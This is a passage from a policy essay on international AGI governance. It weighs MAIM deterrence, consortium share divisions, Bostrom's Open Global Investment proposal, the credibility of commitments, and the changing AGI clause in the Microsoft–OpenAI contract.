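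Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects, and that most laboratories have poor security. They expect verification to improve once states feel threatened enough to accept it. Members of a joint cluster would start with an advantage in verifying what happens there, because their own staff would work inside it, but they would be no better than anyone else at finding a secret project elsewhere.

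**Thresholds.** Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that the trigger for an attack could be fully automated AI research, with thousands of AIs designing their successors. MIRI thinks this is too late, because such research might produce a decisive lead before anyone could respond. A state could also approach the threshold in steps too small to seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that a vague threshold can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because nobody outside the rival governments knows whether they would have attacked the grid without that threat. A consortium could avoid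 much of the dispute by writing thresholds into its treaty, such as the seizure of a data centre or an unapproved training run above 10²⁷ operations.

Researchers disagree about whether the threat of sabotage is credible. Developers can restart a sabotaged training run from the last good copy of the model. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, sabotage slowed the American and Chinese projects but never stopped them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, pointing out that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that a powerful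 state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. In the earlier condition for defection, this makes *L* equal to *S*, so trying is worthwhile at any chance of success above zero. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project from attack would take money and time, and that a state that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its hostile intentions. The objection is weaker for a consortium because a loyal member keeps its share of a working project, so it has more to lose.

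**Escalation.** Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* breaks the argument into three steps and gives each a rough probability, assuming the United States is ahead and China would be the attacker.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China attacks hard enough to delay the American project by at least six months (60%).
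3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying the three gives about 25%. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so a six-month delay would remove most of a lead of that size. The delay would matter less if the leader were already years ahead.

Delaney adds that the United States might continue by using hardened underground data centres or spreading training across many sites. That could make matters worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of small steps states can take before open conflict, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states would have only the threat of missiles left.

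### Could MAIM protect a consortium?

Most founders of "Intelsat for AGI" could hardly use this threat themselves, because they are American allies and would not plausibly bomb an American data centre. China might still protect them indirectly. It could see an American seizure of the joint cluster as a bid for dominance, and the United States might hold back for fear of China's response.

The same fear could also lead China to act against the consortium. China might see a cluster shared by nine countries but closed to China as much like an American project, and data centres in Germany or Japan would then become targets as well. This is another reason for MacAskill's hope that China would join later.

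MAIM also conflicts with keeping model weights safe. It works best when rivals can see into each other's projects and damage them. Delaney therefore lists building data centres in remote places and not adopting the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies MAIM's supporters might want. A consortium that left its networks open enough for China to watch would also make its weights easier to steal.

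Later versions try to replace attacks with joint control of computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues already included inspections and shared off-switches. MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would delay some of AI's benefits as well as its dangers. A more ambitious version would gather most frontier chips at a few sites under an international body. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could together switch off the sites. If one member or the body itself seized control, any state able to attack the sites could still do so as a last resort. The sites would be far from cities to limit deaths.

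That last version would make MAIM a form of joint ownership. It would also face the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, because the leading country would have to hand over its chips before it could be sure the system worked.

Partners can also prepare to live with a defector's lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against AI-enabled forces, regardless of who reaches AGI first. If the members of a consortium did the same, a defector would gain less from its lead. These defences would already be in place, so unlike sanctions or sabotage, they would not depend on noticing the defection in time.

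### How large a share would keep the strongest member in?

Members can also raise the value of staying. Suppose again that a defector that wins takes the whole venture, a loser gets nothing, and the risk of a shared catastrophe is 10%. A member then stays if its share is at least 0.9 times its chance of winning.

| Host's chance of winning if it defects | Smallest share that keeps it in | Left for everyone else |
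|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 58% | 52% | 48% |
| 80% | 72% | 28% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 14.5% |

If the United States' chance of winning rose to 80% as AGI approached, its 52% share would no longer keep it in. Its partners would have to give it another 20% of the venture simply because it had become more dangerous. They might still accept, since keeping 28% is better than losing everything. But as the earlier example showed, no division works if both sides gain enough by striking first.

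Profit shares can also prevent a race by narrowing the gap between first and second place, but a very large prize would have to be split almost equally. In RAND's game of two racing countries, first place was worth 10 and second place 2, and each country gained by racing as long as the gap was above 5. If the winner had to give the loser more than 1.5, first place would be worth less than 8.5 and second place more than 3.5, so neither country would gain by racing alone. If first place were worth 102 instead of 10, the winner would have to give up more than 47.5, which would leave the two prizes almost equal.

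A loser might care more about access to the models than about money. A written guarantee of access offers little protection if the host controls the only working copy, as the American order of June 2026 showed. The partners could keep their own copies, but that would make secret copying easier. Running the model in sealed devices on the partners' territory is a reasonable compromise if the devices work.

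MacAskill's design also offers 10% of the equity and a pledge on sovereignty to states in good standing, which stay out of frontier AI. If 150 states divided the 10% equally, each would own 0.07%. A share that small may be enough to keep most of them out, because they have almost no chance of winning a race. These shares do little to restrain a founder directly, but they could make it harder for a defector to find a foreign state to host its data centres, if that state would lose its share by helping.

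### Bostrom's Open Global Investment

All these payments are meant for a project owned by governments. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting private investors worldwide own it instead. One or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of a host country, and almost anyone could buy shares. Bostrom thinks today's AI industry is already fairly close to this.

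In Bostrom's main example, a single American company called AGI Corp sells several classes of shares. All of them earn profits, but some carry 10 or 1,000 votes each instead of one. Only citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI might be allowed to buy the shares with extra votes. Foreign governments, including rivals, could also invest, up to a limit such as 20% per country. The United States would promise not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell. The company would place some data centres and model weights abroad. Foreign states could also hold keys that let a large enough group of them shut down the American sites.

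Bostrom claims that this fits the incentives of powerful people and governments better than a treaty project such as "Intelsat for AGI", mainly for these reasons:

- Politicians and business leaders who own shares would lose money if their government seized the company. Multinational firms already use this method in countries with weak courts, where they bring in prominent local families as co-investors.
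- Rival countries could profit from the leading project instead of racing against it or sabotaging it.
- The company could start under ordinary corporate law, without years of treaty negotiations or hundreds of billions in public money. Existing AI companies would also prefer it to a project that reduced them to contractors.

Bostrom also compares open investment with a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. On an inequality scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person owns everything), that project would score about 0.96, compared with an estimated 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. So even by Bostrom's figures, open investment would be very unequal, though somewhat less so than the nationalised project.

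The incentives are a convincing reason to join, since investors can put in as much as they like without needing approval from nine parliaments. They are less convincing as protection against the host government, which could confiscate only the foreigners' shares and leave American investors owning a larger part of the company. Some of those investors would object because they have property abroad that other governments could take in return, but others would simply get richer. Bostrom admits that an AGI company would be a more tempting target than an arms manufacturer, since it might make enormous profits while employing few people.

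Shares also protect foreign owners' income better than their countries' security. The United States could keep paying dividends to these owners while refusing to sell their countries its best models. Bostrom accepts that China might therefore build its own AGI even if it trusted every American promise about property. The host country would also collect most of the tax on the company's profits, which would give other countries another reason to prefer a treaty project.

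A treaty gives its founders a direct say over how the project deploys its models, which ordinary shareholders in a foreign company would not have. Members of a treaty project could combine the two approaches by letting their citizens buy shares in it, as MacAskill's design lets companies do, so that a seizure would also hurt people with influence over the government that ordered it.

### Do promises bind after a decisive lead?

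Profit shares, guaranteed access and pledges on sovereignty are all promises about what the leader will do later. As Patell and Guest argued, a country with a decisive lead might no longer need other countries' trust. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise argue that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances.

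Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that no realistic commitment can change a state's incentives when its survival is at stake. They still expect cooperation to work, because they think racing is so dangerous that no informed state would want to race alone. In their illustration, two countries that both hold back get a payoff of 10 each, and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country then does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same. At that probability, either choice has an expected payoff of about 1.1. Inspections would only have to give each country that much confidence in the other.

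The result depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 20, a country would race even if it were certain that the other was holding back. Katzke and Futerman get a low number because they count the dangers of war, loss of control and the collapse of democracy at home. A leader who dismissed those dangers would expect a higher payoff and might choose to race.

Delaney suggests one promise that might last. The developers could train the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same restriction. This would bind the United States more firmly than a treaty that Congress can override. But partners would have to check that the training had worked, and Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. Even without this safeguard, the leader might decide that dominating other countries would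 do it more harm than good. For example, it could lose trade, and it could lose cities if its rival still had some nuclear weapons.

### A contract written for AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to settle in advance, by contract, what would happen when AGI arrived. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology. The licence and the other commercial terms covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached. The clause was meant to prevent a commercial investor from controlling AGI. It also gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early, because the declaration would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's most valuable product.

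The companies revised the terms on 28 October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's licence to models and products would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Microsoft also received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI's new for-profit company and the right to pursue AGI alone or with others.

The new arrangement did not last long either. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the two companies as stating on 27 February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Exactly two months later they announced another agreement. OpenAI says Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever progress its technology makes.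 Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read this as the end of the AGI condition.

| | Original terms | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | Nobody needs to |
| Microsoft's licence | Excludes AGI | To 2032, including models after AGI | To 2032, but not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Only for technology before AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | To 2030, with a cap |

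Neither company broke the contract. Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence, but it no longer has to share revenue with OpenAI, and it will still receive payments if OpenAI develops AGI before 2030. Before the April agreement, OpenAI had planned to buy 2 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI had been the weaker company in 2019, but now it had another backer and could ask Microsoft for better terms. Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

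The contract therefore changed twice before anyone had to apply it to AGI, even though both companies could have gone to an American court. States in a dispute over a joint cluster would have no court with comparable power over them. But the companies did replace an event they could argue about with fixed dates and a large shareholding. The Decoder expects Microsoft to profit mainly as a shareholder from now on, so Microsoft would gain from OpenAI's success without having to settle whether a model counts as AGI. This gives some support to Bostrom's view that shares align interests better than specially written rules.

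MacAskill's draft treaty still ties the deadline for its permanent settlement to the arrival of AGI. The members would have to agree on when AGI had arrived, and if the United States expected its lead to keep growing, it would have a reason to say that AGI was not here yet.
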